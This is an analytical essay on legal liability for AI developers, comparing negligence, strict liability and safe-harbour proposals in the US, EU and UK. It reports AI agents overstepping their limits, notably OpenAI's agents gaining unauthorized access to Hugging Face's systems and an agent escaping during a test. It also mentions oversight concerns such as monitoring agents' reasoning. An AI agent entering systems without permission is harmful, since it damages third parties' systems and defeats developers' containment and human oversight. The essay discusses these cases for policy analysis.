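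One pending lawsuit does seek a narrow guarantee. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September. The group wants a California court to forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter anyone else's computers without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the group wins, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Google after the Munich ruling. It could not promise that its agents would never misbehave, but it could keep them off the internet during tests.

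### Reasonable or merely not reckless

The day after that lawsuit, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He described his view "in layman's terms" as "if you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, that is strict liability, but the bill he had just announced with Democratic Senator Chris Murphy seems to require less.

Press accounts describe its standard in two ways. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. According to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026), developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

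A reckless developer knows about a serious risk and ignores it. A developer that honestly believed its test environment was secure, but had not checked it properly, would have been careless but perhaps not reckless. If so, it would be liable under a negligence standard but not under a recklessness standard. Neither standard would require the developer to make hacking impossible.

Hawley argued that AI agents are "a product", and that people who make a product recklessly should answer for the damage, such as a crashed hospital emergency room. He did not base this argument on a claim that AI cannot be made safe.

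The Hawley–Murphy bill also addresses a gap in the criminal law. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent breaks into a computer without being told to. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The bill would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

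A standard of reasonable care works best when developers understand what they are building. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the hearing that this understanding may not last. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. People would then resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI systems, and would rely on explanations written by AI. It's hard to say what reasonable care would require of people in that position, though it might require developers to avoid reaching it.

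Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wanted evaluations during development and internal use, and a record of agents' reasoning. A court could also use such a record to determine whether the developer had missed a warning.

Other proposals rest on reasonable care too. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would require developers and businesses that deploy AI to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This requirement only partly answers Li's objection about unpredictable uses. A developer may foresee that criminals will misuse its model without foreseeing the particular crime, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough to make the harm foreseeable.

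In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan suggests keeping negligence law but making it easier to use. If a new car's brakes fail on an ordinary drive, many American courts let a jury infer that the car was defective even if the driver cannot identify the fault. Ramakrishnan would extend this "malfunction doctrine" to negligence claims over AI. A case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something very like a crime, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people are entitled to expect.

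Under this rule, Hugging Face would not have to explain how OpenAI's agents escaped. OpenAI could still try to convince the jury that it had been careful, but it would need evidence about its own precautions, not just a general remark that all models sometimes misbehave. The proposal therefore deals well with secrecy, which is often the injured person's main problem, but it doesn't help someone injured by a developer that was careful.

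### Paying regardless of care

The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks American judges are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told Hawley's hearing that the common law is flexible enough to handle new technology, but he too encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability.

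On 7 October Trahan released a draft that would do so. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, calls the draft the CLAIM Act and reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

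In September 2025, Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin also introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the act combines several kinds of claim. Some depend on whether the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design. Another covers unreasonably dangerous defects present when the system was deployed, and a developer can be liable for these even if it was careful.

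In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" A toy maker can usually prevent the defect, so his argument is about treating companies equally. The bill's sponsors did not argue that AI safety is impossible, and Hawley's argument would be just as good if someone found a way to make AI perfectly safe.

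The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures published in July, relies on an impossibility claim. Among its reasons for strict liability is "an inability to eliminate that risk through reasonable care". Judges normally weigh this factor when they decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Under the model bill, legislators would decide it in advance for every frontier model.

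As worded, this reason is too weak to justify strict liability. Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk of driving either, and drivers are generally liable only for negligence. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), makes a better argument, that developing frontier AI carries a *high* risk "even with safeguards in place". That is an estimate about today's systems and safeguards. No theorem supports it, and better safeguards could make it false.

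The institute also makes an impossibility claim on behalf of victims, arguing that proving negligence is "an impossible burden" because developers keep the evidence inside their laboratories. This is too strong, since courts can order companies to hand over documents, though the process is slow and expensive. Disclosure rules or Ramakrishnan's doctrine could ease this problem without strict liability.

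The model bill applies only to catastrophes, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries count together if models from the same developer caused them within twelve months, even in separate events. A company whose chatbots contributed to 100 suicides in a year might therefore be strictly liable for all of them, but if there were 99, the victims' families would have to use ordinary law.

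Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that a model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". But the institute partly concedes the point that Li raised. A company that lets the public download a model is liable for what others do with it only if the catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years. Businesses that deploy frontier models are exempt, and a developer cannot use a contract to shift the cost to them. The model bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so it leaves open what would happen if a disaster cost more than the company could pay.

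### Safe harbours

Other legislators start from a similar premise, that nobody can make AI entirely safe, but reach the opposite conclusion, that developers who have done what the law specifies should not have to fear ruinous lawsuits.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have given developers a defence against personal injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in spring 2026, would protect a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe if the developer had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plan and reports.

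The Illinois bill would excuse avoidable harm as well as unavoidable harm. A developer could negligently omit a cheap and effective precaution and still owe the victims nothing if it published its reports on time. A narrower bill could protect only developers that took every precaution a careful company would take, but negligence law already does that. The California idea is easier to defend if the certifying body is strict, since a developer would at least know beforehand what it had to do. But developers would choose and pay the certifier, and they might prefer a lenient one.

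AI companies' warnings about their own products have not won them much sympathy in Washington. "AI CEOs now say the end of the world is near", Hawley wrote in September, "but they want an antitrust exemption as a reward?" He proposed making them liable instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also rejected government protection for the companies. "We cannot absolve you of responsibility", he said, as quoted in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

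Not all the companies want lighter duties, at least in public. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have kept negligence as the basis for claims, so an injured person would still have had to show that the company was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's carelessness had caused the AI system to do what it did.

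On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. "We call it cheap, dangerous junk", she said of the charger, and its manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, objected that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and accused the Greens and Socialists of "screaming for more regulation".

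Neither side's argument depended on whether AI can be made safe. Van Sparrentak's charger example is also puzzling, because the EU's new product liability directive will already treat software much like a charger. The hacks of 2026 exposed different gaps in that directive. It covers products that a company has put on the market, which excludes an agent that escapes during a test, and it does not fully protect businesses such as Hugging Face.

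Van Sparrentak did ask for a law that covers testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies run experiments that go wrong. Merely reviving the 2022 proposal would help such victims only if they could show that the developer had been careless.

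Kokalari is right that the AI Act contains many rules, but they are meant to reduce risk. For high-risk systems, the Act requires providers to reduce the dangers until they can judge the residual risk "acceptable". It therefore accepts that compliant systems will harm some people, and it does not provide for their compensation. Parts of the Act are not yet in force, some because of amendments on which Kokalari led Parliament's work.

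The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on product liability in October 2026. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the EU's original 1985 rules, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that customers download or use online.

If Parliament extended the Act to such software, the Act's development-risk defence would be generous to AI companies. Its test is whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect", while the test in the EU's text is whether scientific knowledge made discovery possible at all. An AI company could therefore try to show that its competitors would have missed the problem too.

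### Can liability replace regulation?

The Trump administration has supported liability largely as an alternative to new rules. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make AI's creators liable for their products. Read literally, this is wrong, because liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm but not the knowledge of how to prevent it.

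*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. Few precedents settle how careful AI companies have to be, or how to divide the blame between the developer of an agent and the business using it. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) likewise argues that legislators would have to change the law before liability could rein in these agents.

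Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, accepts half of the administration's position. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that AI companies should certainly pay for the damage they cause. He objects to people on the "technolibertarian right" who use this as an argument against regulation, which he says "simply doesn't follow", and he argues that without the right regulation, "liability is pointless".

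Marcus's logic is right. Motorists need a licence and must also compensate the people they injure. His last remark goes too far, because people are already suing AI companies under ordinary law, and the lawyer Ryan Clarkson told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can do much of what is needed. Still, regulation would strengthen their lawsuits. A plaintiff who has to prove negligence needs evidence of what careful developers do and what went wrong, and published safety plans, audits and incident reports would supply some of it.

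The Hugging Face case illustrates another limit of liability. A break-in may do only modest damage and yet show that a company cannot contain its agents. Ordinary compensation would cover only the damage, whereas a regulator could order the company to stop the tests until it had fixed the problem.

The administration's measures so far are mostly voluntary. On 29 September AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later his new AI task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, but did not specify what would happen if they failed to.

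European conservatives make the reverse argument, citing regulation as a substitute for liability. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents, and Kokalari cites the same Act as a reason not to add liability rules. Like the politicians across the Atlantic who would rely on liability instead, they want fewer laws. Relying on either tool alone would leave a gap that the other could partly fill.

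Congress may soon consider independent testing of AI and liability for it together. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing legislation on both subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). They take control in January but would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.
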